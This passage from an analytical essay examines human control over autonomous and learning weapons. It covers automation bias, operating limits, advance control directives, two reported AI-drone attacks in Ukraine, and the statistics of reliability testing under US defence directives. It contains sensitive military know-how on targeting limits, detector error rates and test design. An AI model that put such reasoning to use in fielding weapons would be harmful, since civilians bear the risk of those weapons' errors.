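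Experiments can separate these explanations by varying who gives the advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, in some cases with advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust the software. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a trained crew under fire would show the same bias. But it suggests that a short introduction to AI could leave a supervisor trusting it too much.

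Nathan Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that because of automation bias, people who approve a machine's recommendations may have less control than people who launch a weapon they can't call back. The person who launches the weapon has to think about the whole attack beforehand, whereas the person who approves recommendations sees the machine's answer first and may simply defer to it. This is plausible when the person launching the weapon has time to think and the person approving recommendations doesn't. But software can recommend an attack's limits as well as its targets. If a tired officer accepts an area and a time window that a planning program proposed, the same bias has affected the decision before launch.

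A supervisor's control over the weapon depends on the situation, and Miller distinguishes three. In the easiest, supervisors have enough time and information to judge each attack separately, and can stop any of them. In a mass attack by enemy aircraft, nobody can judge each shot, but a commander can still decide whether the weapon should start firing and whether it should continue. The hardest situation involves a single attacker near civilians. A supervisor could physically press the override but has no time to judge reliably whether to do so, even though the danger to the civilians makes that judgement morally necessary. Miller thinks using the weapon could be justified even then, if the attacker would otherwise kill a very large number of people. That may be right, but a justification for using the weapon with little control doesn't show that the override provides any.

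### Limits fixed before release

If supervision is so fragile, perhaps the commander should exercise all control before release. Operating limits are the bounds people set at that stage, such as area, time and types of target. Wood argues that these limits can give a commander meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can contact.

Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that identifies targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from construction sites and farmland, or use it at night when farmers are indoors. The commander can also require several sensors to agree before an attack, raise the confidence threshold for attacking, or load a list of markings for objects it must never strike. Borrowing a distinction from Sean Welsh, Wood says human control matters in the "policy loop", where people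 set the rules, rather than in the "firing loop", where the weapon applies them.

Some of these limits are more reliable than others. A drone with fuel for five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away, whatever its software does. A boundary on a digital map works only while the drone can determine its position. Jamming of satellite navigation is common in Ukraine, and International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes a Russian drone that navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. If that comparison fails, the drone can leave the permitted area while its software still places it inside.

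Wood also compares the commander to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The soldier can't rule out that civilians are inside and can't direct the fragments, but does control the grenade. Wood argues that we never fully control outcomes, only the actions and processes we set in motion. He says that even someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun, and is using that control with gross negligence.

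The gunman example is a problem for the argument, because if he still has control, then control does not protect the people below. Elsewhere, Wood also requires users to know the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee its effects and narrow the possible results. With a learned system, it is uncertain whether anyone can do so. A grenade's fragments scatter at random around a known point, whereas a classifier that has learned to associate generator lorries with launchers will make the same mistake with every such lorry, perhaps far from anything the commander had in mind.

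Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, adds that once a drone is flying under jamming, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike. The paper concludes that human control is then an illusion, which goes too far, since the drone's fuel still limits its range. But the lack of verification is a serious problem for a commander who relies on such limits, because undiscovered mistakes can't lead to better ones. Many of these drones explode, and an onboard recorder would help only if somebody recovered it.

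Wood's argument works best for narrow tasks. In his example, a combatant wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square, so the weapon only has to find them. A weapon pursuing an end state must determine much more. Wood says that programs should not be open-ended and that responsible use demands narrow limits of place and time. He also excludes weapons that learn in the field, because people would no longer have the control his argument assumes.

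### Area, time and error rate

The American directive on autonomous weapons asks for limits on time and area, and a simple calculation shows why they help. Suppose that every mistaken attack begins when the weapon encounters a civilian vehicle and misclassifies it. Then

$$W = \lambda \times A \times T \times e$$

where $W$ is the expected number of wrongful attacks, $\lambda$ is the number of civilian encounters per square kilometre per hour, $A$ is the area, $T$ is the number of hours, and $e$ is the error rate, the share of encounters that end in an attack. All the numbers below are invented.

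| | Encounters per km² per hour | Area (km²) | Hours | Error rate | Expected wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide limits | 0.5 | 20 | 4 | 1% | 0.4 |
| Tight limits | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 1% | 0.05 |
| Tight limits, worse errors | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 0.5 |

With the wide limits, the weapon meets 40 civilian vehicles per mission and wrongly attacks an average of two every five missions. Halving the area and cutting the time to a quarter reduces this to one every twenty missions. The commander can therefore reduce the expected number of wrongful attacks by a factor of eight without understanding how the weapon classifies vehicles.

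This holds only if the error rate is known and stable. If smoke over the valley raises it from 1 per cent to more than 8, the tight limits produce more wrongful attacks than the wide ones did on a clear day. The estimate has to come from tests, which may not have included smoke. Even a correct average can mislead. If nearly all the errors involve one make of tractor, and the farmers in this valley all drive that make, the weapon may attack most of the tractors it meets.

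The encounter rate can also change, because a road that is empty on Tuesday may be full on market day, and people fleeing the fighting may drive into the permitted area. Expected harm also adds up over repeated missions. Eight missions under the tight limits carry the same expected harm as one under the wide limits, so a commander who approves each flight separately could miss the total.

A shorter time limit is not always safer either. The patient plan in the earlier example spared civilians only because the weapon had time to wait for the traffic to clear. A one-hour limit would leave it only the hasty plan. Commanders could avoid this by limiting the hours when the weapon may fire, rather than the hours when it may fly and watch, if it has enough fuel to wait.

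### A directive written in advance

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a military "advance control directive" that would record what an autonomous system may do while nobody can reach it. The proposal is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and others, by working through possible missions in a simulator. The simulator can change the speed of events, so the team could slow down a cyber attack that takes less than a second and examine each decision, or compress weeks of an underwater patrol into an afternoon. The directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk.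 It would also set out who is responsible for each function and what the system must record for later review. Devitt suggests that the commander who signs the directive should know the system intimately, and that more senior commanders should understand at least the system's main decision points.

This partly answers the objection to relying on limits, because it gives someone the time and knowledge to choose them well. It would be better than having an officer fill in coordinates ten minutes before launch. But it is still a proposal, and Devitt, who uses Australian policy as a case study, says that Australia has not adopted it.

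The comparison with medicine is weakest at the moment of use. When a patient can't speak, a doctor reads the directive, looks at the patient and judges whether this is the situation the patient had in mind. In Devitt's scheme, the autonomous system compares its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive. If it has mistaken a farm for a missile site, it will apply the instructions for missile sites. In Devitt's example of such an error, a sensor may report 95 per cent confidence that an object is an enemy lorry when the enemy has only put out cardboard wheels, or when fog makes every vehicle look like a lorry. The figure measures how well the image fits the trained model, not the chance that a lorry is there.

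A directive can instruct the system to hold fire when its surroundings look unfamiliar. This is a sensible default, but it depends on the system detecting that they are unfamiliar. The cardboard wheels deceive the system because they resemble something it has learned to recognise, so they would not trigger the instruction.

### When more supervision could do harm

Hua rejects the principle of "the more control, the better", whereas most writers treat human intervention as a safeguard and disagree about how much of it a weapon needs. Hua argues that learning weapons may one day process far more information than a person can, and faster. A supervisor who doesn't understand the system may then cancel a good decision because they can't tell it from a malfunction. Hua therefore thinks the law should not insist on human approval before every attack, or on the ability to override the weapon at every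 moment. Hua would judge a weapon by whether it will predictably comply with the law of armed conflict, and would have its makers optimise that compliance as far as possible.

Part of this is clearly right, since a person who overrides a correct decision to hold fire makes the attack worse, and the Patriot crews show that adding people doesn't guarantee better decisions. Hua cites the legal scholar Peter Margulies, who says it is an empirical question whether human input prevents civilian casualties or adds to the risk. Margulies would have the weapon request human review in riskier places, such as a city, while keeping an override available. This uses scarce human attention where it is most useful, but a weapon can't request review when its communications are jammed.

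Heather Roff and Richard Moyes want human legal judgement on each attack. They argue that people who decide only at higher levels, further from the attack in place and time, know less about the surroundings, until they can predict little or nothing of the outcome. Hua opposes their position and replies that the weapon could update its information while it operates. But this doesn't address Roff and Moyes's concern, which is how much the people who answer for the weapon know.

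Opacity is also a problem for Hua's own test. If a supervisor can't detect a malfunction because nobody understands how the system decides, the people who certify it beforehand don't understand it either. They can still observe its results over many trials, which a supervisor facing one decision can't do. This is an advantage for a weapon that no longer learns and is used in familiar conditions. But Hua's weapons constantly learn from experience, so the results would describe an earlier version. The main evidence for their promise is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, but Go has fixed rules and an unambiguous winner. Miller makes the same point about chess, where both sides know the whole board and every legal move, while the meaning of "proportionate" harm in war is open to dispute.

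Miller nevertheless denies that unpredictability must rule out self-learning weapons. He argues that control is a matter of degree and that a small loss of it may be acceptable in restricted conditions. The weapon would carry a small payload over a few kilometres and have good sensor data. It would be used where civilians had left long ago and the stakes were very high. It might also be unable to update itself during a mission.

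Miller's argument depends heavily on that last condition, which makes the weapon a series of frozen systems. The argument is therefore persuasive for weapons that people retrain and recheck, but much less so for one that changes during combat. Small payloads and empty ground would limit the damage from either kind, but would not make its behaviour easier to predict.

Miller also wants to prohibit weapons that nobody can override, and finds it hard to see why anyone would design one when a supervised version is possible. One reason is that jamming can cut the link between a supervised weapon and its operator. A prohibition would have to specify what the weapon must do when that link fails, because if it may keep attacking, it becomes the kind of weapon Miller wants to ban.

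### Two attacks in Ukraine

New Scientist reported the first of two relevant cases on 10 June 2026, according to Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The story came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone-maker who supplied the technology, and Crooks and Liars' *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (2026) reproduces his account. He said a one-off test about two years earlier sent ten quadcopters towards the front line. They flew 3 to 5 kilometres in around ten minutes, and then an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video.

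According to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, Kokhanovskyy did not oversee the test, which a military unit carried out near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Human-piloted drones flew over the area afterwards, and he listed the results as a couple of soldiers and a truck. No recording shows the autonomous drones attacking them. 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* adds that nobody has published other direct proof, and that Ukrainian rules require a person to make the final decision to strike.

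So the deaths are inferred from a later inspection, and the public account comes from a supplier who wasn't in charge. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes without qualification that the drones killed at least two combatants, which is firmer than the evidence allows. If Kokhanovskyy described the drones accurately, the case shows what control looks like when it consists only of limits. A weapon that attacks everything it sees has a 100 per cent error rate for any civilian it meets. At the invented encounter rate used above, fifteen minutes over one square kilometre would produce 0.125 wrongful attacks, more than twice the figure for the careful weapon searching ten square kilometres for an hour. Safety then depends entirely on choosing a place without civilians. Even there, the weapon would attack soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, whom the law protects.

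The second case has more physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises an investigation by The New York Times, which relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and people who had examined the wreckage. These sources said operators directed the drone to the petrol station and its software selected a target during the last part of the flight. The software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching them.

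Investigators found small Nvidia computers in wreckage from such drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. About five others flew with the one that killed the three people, and none of them gave off radio signals, according to Proto Thema's *Πόλεμος στην Ουκρανία*. This is good evidence that nobody was steering, but a drone without a radio could also fly to a fixed point. The evidence that the software chose targets is its unencrypted code, which listed the kinds of object to recognise and attack. The reports are less clear about which drones the code came from. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, places the computer and its readable software in "the wreckage", while The Insider refers to computers from other Russian drones.

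People chose the petrol station, although headlines such as Katola's and Ruberry's (2026) *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* can suggest that the drone roamed the city in search of victims. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths, and answers that the operators selected a category of target rather than a victim. But they also selected a place where civilians buy fuel, while they still had complete control. The deaths also fall outside the calculation above, which counts only civilians whom the weapon mistakes for targets. This drone seems to have killed people it had not targeted, because it could not fly around a building.

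Neither case shows a weapon learning during battle. According to International Business Times, drones of the Zaporizhzhia kind search for categories they learned from images before launch, and nothing in the accounts of the Ukrainian test suggests that its drones updated themselves. Both cases are evidence about weapons without a link to an operator, which can be beyond the operator's control even if they learn nothing after release.

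### Control over the limits and control over conduct

The operators at Zaporizhzhia controlled where their drone went but not how it behaved when a building stood in the way. Similarly, a commander can draw a boundary around the valley, give the weapon two hours, forbid attacks near the village and load only four small missiles. These choices limit the harm the weapon can do, but they don't determine whether it attacks the launcher beside the school first or last, whether it waits for a bus to pass, or what it does about a vehicle unlike anything in its training data.

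The less a weapon's limits leave open, the closer control over the limits comes to control over its conduct. The two are almost the same when a crew fires a homing missile at a particular frigate in an empty sea. A commander who asks for an end state deliberately leaves to the weapon the choices that the limits don't settle. The commander can take those choices back by naming the launchers, fixing the order of attack and specifying the route. But that requires knowing where the launchers are, and the commander sent the weapon to search the valley because nobody knew their location.

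## How is the weapon's reliability tested, and what can tests show?

A commander who sends a weapon to find launchers in unknown locations relies on someone else's estimate of how often the weapon goes wrong. The estimate is usually a reliability figure, which is the probability that a system will perform a stated function under stated conditions for a stated time. A figure of 99 per cent therefore means little unless the function, conditions and time are given. It could describe an hour of running a camera on a workbench or a week of search flights.

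### Component, mission and conduct

Component reliability is how often one part does its job, for example how often the classifier detects a launcher. Mission reliability is how often the weapon achieves the end state. Conduct reliability is how often it completes a mission without making an attack that the law or the commander's orders prohibit.

A weapon can be less reliable on a mission than its components are in tests. Suppose a weapon's classifier detects 95 per cent of launchers, a valley contains four launchers, and friendly aircraft are safe only if the weapon destroys all four. If the detections are independent, the weapon finds all four on about 81 per cent of missions (0.95⁴). It destroys all four less often, because some missiles will miss.

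A weapon can also have an excellent mission record but a poor conduct record. The weapon imagined earlier, which clears the valley on every flight but hits an ambulance on one in twenty, has a mission record of 100 per cent and a conduct record of 95 per cent.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the Patriot's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. His *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) reports that American Patriot units made eleven engagements there. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy Hornet. On these figures, the Patriot succeeded whenever it engaged a real ballistic missile, but 18 per cent of its engagements were attacks on friendly aircraft. A pilot would want to know what share of friendly aircraft the Patriot fired on, but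 the totals can't show this because they leave out the aircraft that flew past safely.

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires testers to measure separately how often a system performs its assigned tasks correctly and how often it performs unintended ones. However, the manual excludes reinforcement learning, the method used in most military studies of outcome-seeking software, until test procedures for it mature.

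### How many clean missions are enough?

Suppose testers want to show that the weapon completes at least 99 per cent of its missions without a forbidden act. The simplest test is to fly a fixed number of missions and pass the weapon only if it commits no forbidden act in any of them.

If the probability of a clean mission is $R$, the probability of $n$ clean missions in a row is $R^n$. The testers don't want a weapon with a reliability of only $R$ to get through by luck. If $C$ is the confidence they want, they will accept a chance of at most $1 - C$ that this happens, so they need

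$$R^n \le 1 - C$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln R \le \ln(1 - C)$. Because $R$ is less than 1, $\ln R$ is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1 - C)}{\ln R}$$

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the weapon's reliability is at least 0.99, testers need 299 missions without a failure. This number is ln(0.05) divided by ln(0.99), or −2.996 divided by −0.01005, which gives 298.1 and is rounded up.

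| Reliability to show | Clean missions needed at 95% confidence | Missions with a forbidden act, per 1,000, at that reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 29,956 | 0.1 |

The 95 per cent confidence level means that a weapon with a reliability of 0.99 or worse has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. It does not mean that a weapon that passed has a 95 per cent chance of having a reliability above 0.99. If a manufacturer submitted twenty versions that each had a reliability of exactly 0.99, one would pass on average.

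A good weapon can also fail the test. One with a true reliability of 0.999 has about a one in four chance of at least one failure in 299 missions. Testers can allow for this by planning from the start to accept a single failure, but then they need 473 missions.

Flying is expensive, and flight tests can be far smaller than this. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software that alters a pilot's commands to keep an aircraft within safety limits. Its developers tested it on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, on several flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, with a human pilot in the loop. It passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. If those had been 14 independent trials of a single task, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the software was at least about 81 per cent reliable, which would still allow a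 fairly high failure rate. The developers have further grounds for confidence, since they chose some demanding tests and the software's design has a mathematical basis.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that their conditions match those of real use, and that the system doesn't change.

Suppose the testers fly all 299 missions over one desert range during two dry weeks, with the same ten vehicles standing in for civilian traffic. If the classifier recognises those ten vehicles, it will probably pass every time, so the later flights add almost nothing and the test is closer to ten trials than to 299.

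The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) similarly warns about repeating the same conditions. It estimates that weather, terrain, traffic, enemy action and friendly forces can easily combine in billions to trillions of ways. Testers would not have to try every combination, because a random sample can represent a very large population, as it does in an opinion poll. But to draw that sample they would have to know which conditions the weapon will meet and how often, whereas a pollster can draw from a list of voters.

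A weapon's reliability in combat depends partly on what the enemy does. If the classifier misses launchers under one of a hundred camouflage patterns, a test that chooses patterns at random will score it at about 99 per cent. An enemy who discovers that pattern can put it on every launcher, and the weapon will then miss them all.

It is also harder to estimate how learned software will perform under untested conditions. Testers of an ordinary aircraft can fly it at selected speeds and estimate the rest, because its performance mostly changes smoothly and testers can use physics to predict the exceptions, such as those near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense (2025), in its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, warns that a tiny change in input can cause a sudden change in a learned model's output, and that in most cases no theory predicts where this will happen. Standard statistical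 test designs therefore tend to make such systems look more predictable than they are.

Even an innocent change of conditions can greatly affect how well a system performs. *BVR Sim* (2026) reports an experiment in simulated one-on-one air combat in which a frozen policy, trained only on the F-16, flew five kinds of aircraft for 960 fights each. It won 52.8 per cent of its fights in the F-16, 22.0 per cent in the F/A-18 and 80.1 per cent in the F-22. With 960 fights, chance accounts for only about three percentage points either way, so each figure is a good measurement of the policy in that aircraft, but none would have been a good estimate for another of the three. The results come from archived totals, which makes them weak evidence about training methods in general.

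Simulators can supply thousands of trials cheaply, but they omit some real-world conditions. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), researchers trained a policy in simulation to intercept another aircraft. In early flights, the interceptor struggled to keep a moving target in view, and the researchers could not tell whether the trained controller or the perception system was at fault. They replaced the real target with a virtual one and flew six engagements with it stationary and eight with it moving. The policy could intercept the virtual target, so they concluded that the controller had transferred from simulation to real flight. Using a virtual target was a good way to isolate the controller, but it doesn't show that the whole system can intercept a real aircraft.

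Flight tests also revealed differences from the simulation. In earlier tests, data arrived 10 to 20 times a second, whereas the policy had trained on 40 to 50. Engagements in training stopped at the target, but in the later flights the interceptor flew on through the virtual target, and in three of the six stationary engagements it then manoeuvred aggressively to find the target again. Similarly, if a simulated mission over the valley always ends when the last missile leaves, nobody has tested what the weapon does next.

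### When the weapon changes after the test

A policy's performance can change even when its learned parameters are frozen, because it also depends on the rest of the system. In *BVR Sim*, the researchers normally adjusted the low-level flight controller to suit each aircraft, and the policy won 80.1 per cent of its F-22 fights. When they left the F-16's settings in place, the same policy won none of 960. An armed force that moves a tested policy to a new airframe or camera can invalidate its test results without retraining anything.

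Continual learning routinely invalidates earlier test results. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable until the vehicle has to cross a brown field. A system can also lose what it learned about rare but important situations because its daily work never includes them. A weapon that spends a month over empty desert might get worse at recognising an ambulance.

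If an armed force fields 50 weapons and each learns only from its own missions, they soon become 50 different systems. Repeating the 299-mission test for all of them takes 14,950 clean missions, and the results apply only until the next update. If all 50 had the same hardware and ran the same frozen software, 299 clean missions would cover them all.

The Department of Defense says that every retraining changes a model's performance, and that nobody can generally predict whether the change will be minor or significant. Testers therefore can't assume that a small update will do little harm. A better approach is to test the learning process itself by letting many copies of the model learn from a simulated month of missions and then examining each one. This would show how often learning makes the weapon worse, but only after the kinds of experience in the simulation, and an enemy can expose the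 weapon to other kinds.

### Ten launchers among a thousand vehicles

A detector can do very well in tests and still be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose a valley contains 10 launchers and 1,000 civilian vehicles. The detector finds 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles. On average it produces 9.5 correct detections and 10 wrong ones.

Nothing has malfunctioned. There are a hundred civilian vehicles for every launcher, so a small share of them outnumbers nearly all of the launchers.

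| Civilian vehicles in the valley | Correct detections | Wrong detections | Share of detections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 | 1 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |

The American test manual requires a test strategy to include accuracy, precision and recall, and these give very different impressions of this detector. With 1,000 civilian vehicles, accuracy, the share of all vehicles that it classifies correctly, is about 99 per cent. Recall, the share of launchers that it finds, is 95 per cent. Precision, the share of its detections that are correct, is 49 per cent. Precision is more informative than recall for the farmers in the valley, but they would most want to know the number of wrong detections. If the weapon has no link to an operator, each wrong detection could lead directly to an attack.

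Precision also depends on the proportion of launchers to civilian vehicles that the testers include in their data. In a test with 500 of each, the same detector would make 475 correct detections and 5 wrong ones, a precision of 99 per cent. A commander who read that figure and expected one detection in a hundred to be wrong would find that about one in two was.

To make nine out of ten detections correct in the original valley, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. To show this with a zero-failure test, they would have to test the weapon on 2,995 independently chosen civilian vehicles without a false alarm. Requiring a second sensor to agree may be easier. If it also flags 1 per cent of civilian vehicles and its mistakes are unrelated to the first sensor's, the expected number of wrong detections falls from 10 to 0.1. But if both sensors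 mistake the same kind of tractor for a launcher, the second one hardly helps.

### Looking for failures

Running missions and counting the successes is a slow way to find rare failures, so testers also search for failures directly. In adversarial testing, people or software choose each new test based on the last result, moving towards conditions in which the system performed badly. This usually requires a reliable simulator. It produces a list of failures rather than a failure rate, and an empty list may only mean that the search was poor. It is still the most relevant test for a weapon whose enemy will also be looking for ways to make it fail.

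The manual requires testers to keep an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data and that the developers never see. The set should include unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs. Keeping it secret stops developers from tuning a system to the test, but it can still leave out the vehicles that matter.

Experts can find some safety problems without flying the aircraft. The Department of Defense describes a 2023 case in which experts examined an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after it had gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. They mapped who or what controlled each part of the system, then considered how each command could cause harm if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. One issue was that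 the handover between human and software was sometimes ambiguous. The method doesn't estimate how likely each problem is, and its results depend heavily on the experts who use it.

Formal verification can prove that a property holds in every case a mathematical model covers, which no number of test flights can do. It suits operating limits. For example, engineers might prove that the software never releases a missile outside the permitted area, provided its navigation is correct. They could not prove that it never attacks a school bus, because nobody can write an exact definition of a school bus in terms of pixels. Large networks are also hard to verify. The Department of Defense cites a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model.

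If engineers can't prove that the learned part is safe, they can add a runtime monitor, which watches the system in use and switches to a simpler, more dependable backup when it detects that the learned part can't handle the situation. The VISTA software is a similar protection. An aircraft's backup has to keep it flying, but the backup for a weapon hunting launchers could simply be to hold fire. A monitor can easily detect that the weapon is too low or too far east, but it may not detect that a confident classifier is wrong. Testers also have to examine the monitor, the backup and the switch to the backup, as well as the original system.

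### Testing after release

The Department of Defense accepts that complete testing before fielding is often impossible, and that many of the most serious failures are very rare. It therefore recommends certifying a system for particular tasks, starting with limited ones and adding others as evidence builds, much as a trainee pilot earns qualifications. A launcher-hunting weapon might first be certified to attack isolated radars far from any town. The department's manual also recommends monitoring the system after fielding and being able to return it to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance gets worse.

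This is sensible, but it moves part of the test to places where failures can kill people. It also depends on the armed force finding out about those failures. If the force learns of only half of its weapon's forbidden acts, 299 missions without a report show a conduct reliability of about 98 per cent, not 99. The force may learn of far fewer than half if the weapon is a drone that sends back no video and destroys itself.

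Armed forces can also fail to act on warnings. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) describes anecdotal reports from the 1991 Gulf War that the Patriot's automatic mode misidentified friendly aircraft. None of these close calls ended in a shootdown, so they would all have counted as successes in a zero-failure test. The Army came away trusting the automatic mode more, and twelve years later Patriots destroyed two friendly aircraft.

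### Reliability of a weapon in somebody's hands

So far, only the weapon has been under test. Wood objects to this in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, arguing that a weapon has no general reliability, only reliability for a particular task, in a particular place, with a particular user.

Wood's simplest example is a rifle. It jams more often in a sandy desert than in a laboratory, but a trained marine who keeps clearing the sand may get better results in the desert than a novice would elsewhere. He also discusses anti-radiation missiles, which home in on the strongest radio source in their search area and generally can't tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If someone fires one where both are present and it destroys the civilian transmitter, Wood says the missile has behaved predictably and the fault lies with whoever used it there. He concludes that the right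 comparison is between people using autonomous weapons and people using traditional ones.

The second Patriot shootdown supports him. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had units put their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire before someone took a second look. According to Hawley, radar interference then caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but the units were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and destroyed the Hornet. A test of the launcher alone would not have found the problem, because the launcher did what it was supposed to do. In Armed Forces Journal, Hawley recommends testing the system with its crew and within its organisation, rather than the hardware alone. The Army later added a setting that requires operators to consent explicitly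 to each engagement, and a later test found that the Patriot required more expertise than Army training provided.

Wood's argument is less reassuring about learning weapons than he suggests. Soldiers know that sand jams rifles, and an anti-radiation missile follows a rule that anyone can learn quickly. But even an expert crew can't work around a fault that nobody has found, like the confusion over generator lorries. The crew of a weapon without a radio link also can't do anything after launch, whereas a marine can clear a rifle between shots. Wood replies to worries about opacity by pointing out that combat dogs and human soldiers are opaque too, yet can be highly reliable. This is true, but we know it from experience with them, and the problem is again whether that experience matches the next battle.

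His view also requires more testing. If reliability depends on the terrain and the crew, testers who distinguish four kinds of terrain and three levels of crew training have twelve combinations to examine. Testing each one over 299 missions would take 3,588 missions. Most armed forces would have to test a few combinations and restrict the weapon to those, which would at least be more honest than publishing a single figure.

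### Good enough compared with what?

Even if tests reliably show that the weapon commits one forbidden act per hundred missions, people may accept that figure and still disagree about whether to field the weapon, because they judge the figure by different standards.

Human performance is the obvious standard, and it is not especially high. According to the American research organisation CNA (2018), misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In major combat in Iraq in 2003, friendly fire caused 17 per cent of US casualties. But both figures are shares of casualties, whereas a classifier's error rate is a share of encounters. A fair comparison would need to include the civilians whom soldiers saw and correctly left alone, and armies rarely count them.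 The Department of Defense recommends human baselines for testing autonomous systems, but concedes that relevant ones may not exist.

A fixed tolerance, such as one forbidden act in a thousand missions, avoids this problem. Testers can put it straight into the formula, and it doesn't become easier to meet when soldiers perform badly. But it doesn't account for the alternatives. If the only other way to clear the valley is an artillery barrage that wrongly kills civilians on one mission in twenty, rejecting a weapon that does so on one in a hundred could lead to more civilian deaths.

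That is an argument for comparing the weapon with the best one available for the same job, with trained people using both, which is close to Wood's view. But a bad weapon can win this comparison if the others are worse, and the alternatives should include waiting or not attacking. A better weapon can also increase total harm if it makes attacks easier and therefore more frequent. If the rate of forbidden acts per mission halves but the number of missions quadruples, the number of forbidden acts doubles.

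A fixed ceiling is the better standard for deciding whether anyone should field the weapon, because it applies no matter how poor the alternatives are. Comparing the weapon with the best available alternative is more useful to a commander choosing how to clear a particular valley. Human performance matters mainly when a person could do the same task in the same conditions, which may be impossible if the radio link is jammed.

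Comparing two weapons also takes more evidence than checking one against a fixed limit. If one commits a forbidden act on 1 per cent of missions and the other on 0.5 per cent, a standard statistical test needs about 4,700 missions with each weapon for a four in five chance of detecting the difference. Few armed forces could fly 9,400 test missions for one decision, so most of the evidence that a learning weapon is safer than the alternatives will have to come from simulation.

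## What do military rules require of commanders and those above them?

If most of the evidence for a learning weapon comes from simulation, someone has to decide whether that evidence is good enough to send the weapon to war. In the American armed forces, several people decide this before a commander receives the weapon. Their duties come mainly from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive covering weapons that select their own targets and weapons that home in on targets a person has chosen. It excludes mines and cyber weapons, so it would not apply to a worm like Stuxnet.

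### From the developer to the operator

Suppose an American service wants the weapon that clears the valley. The directive divides the decisions roughly as follows.

| | What they decide | What the directive has them record |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How to build the weapon so that people can exercise judgement over its use and failures are rare | Data sources and design procedures that others can audit |
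| Tester | Whether it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts | Test results, and data from use after fielding |
| Legal reviewer | Whether it is consistent with the law of war and other law | A preliminary review before development and a full one before fielding |
| Senior officials | Whether to develop it, and later whether to field it | Their approval at each stage, or the reason it needed none |
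| Commander | Whether a mission fits what the weapon was built, tested and approved for | Nothing specific |
| Operator | When to activate it and, if possible, when to stop it | Nothing specific |

Three senior officials must agree before a weapon is developed, and three must agree again before it is fielded. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. They must verify, among other things, that the way the weapon selects targets takes account of the risk to everyone and everything other than the target.

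The directive sets no reliability figure for these officials. It requires "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected, and that the risk of unintended attacks be reduced to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. The under secretary for research oversees the setting of minimum thresholds. Officials must therefore decide whether 299 clean test missions are enough or whether 2,995 are needed.

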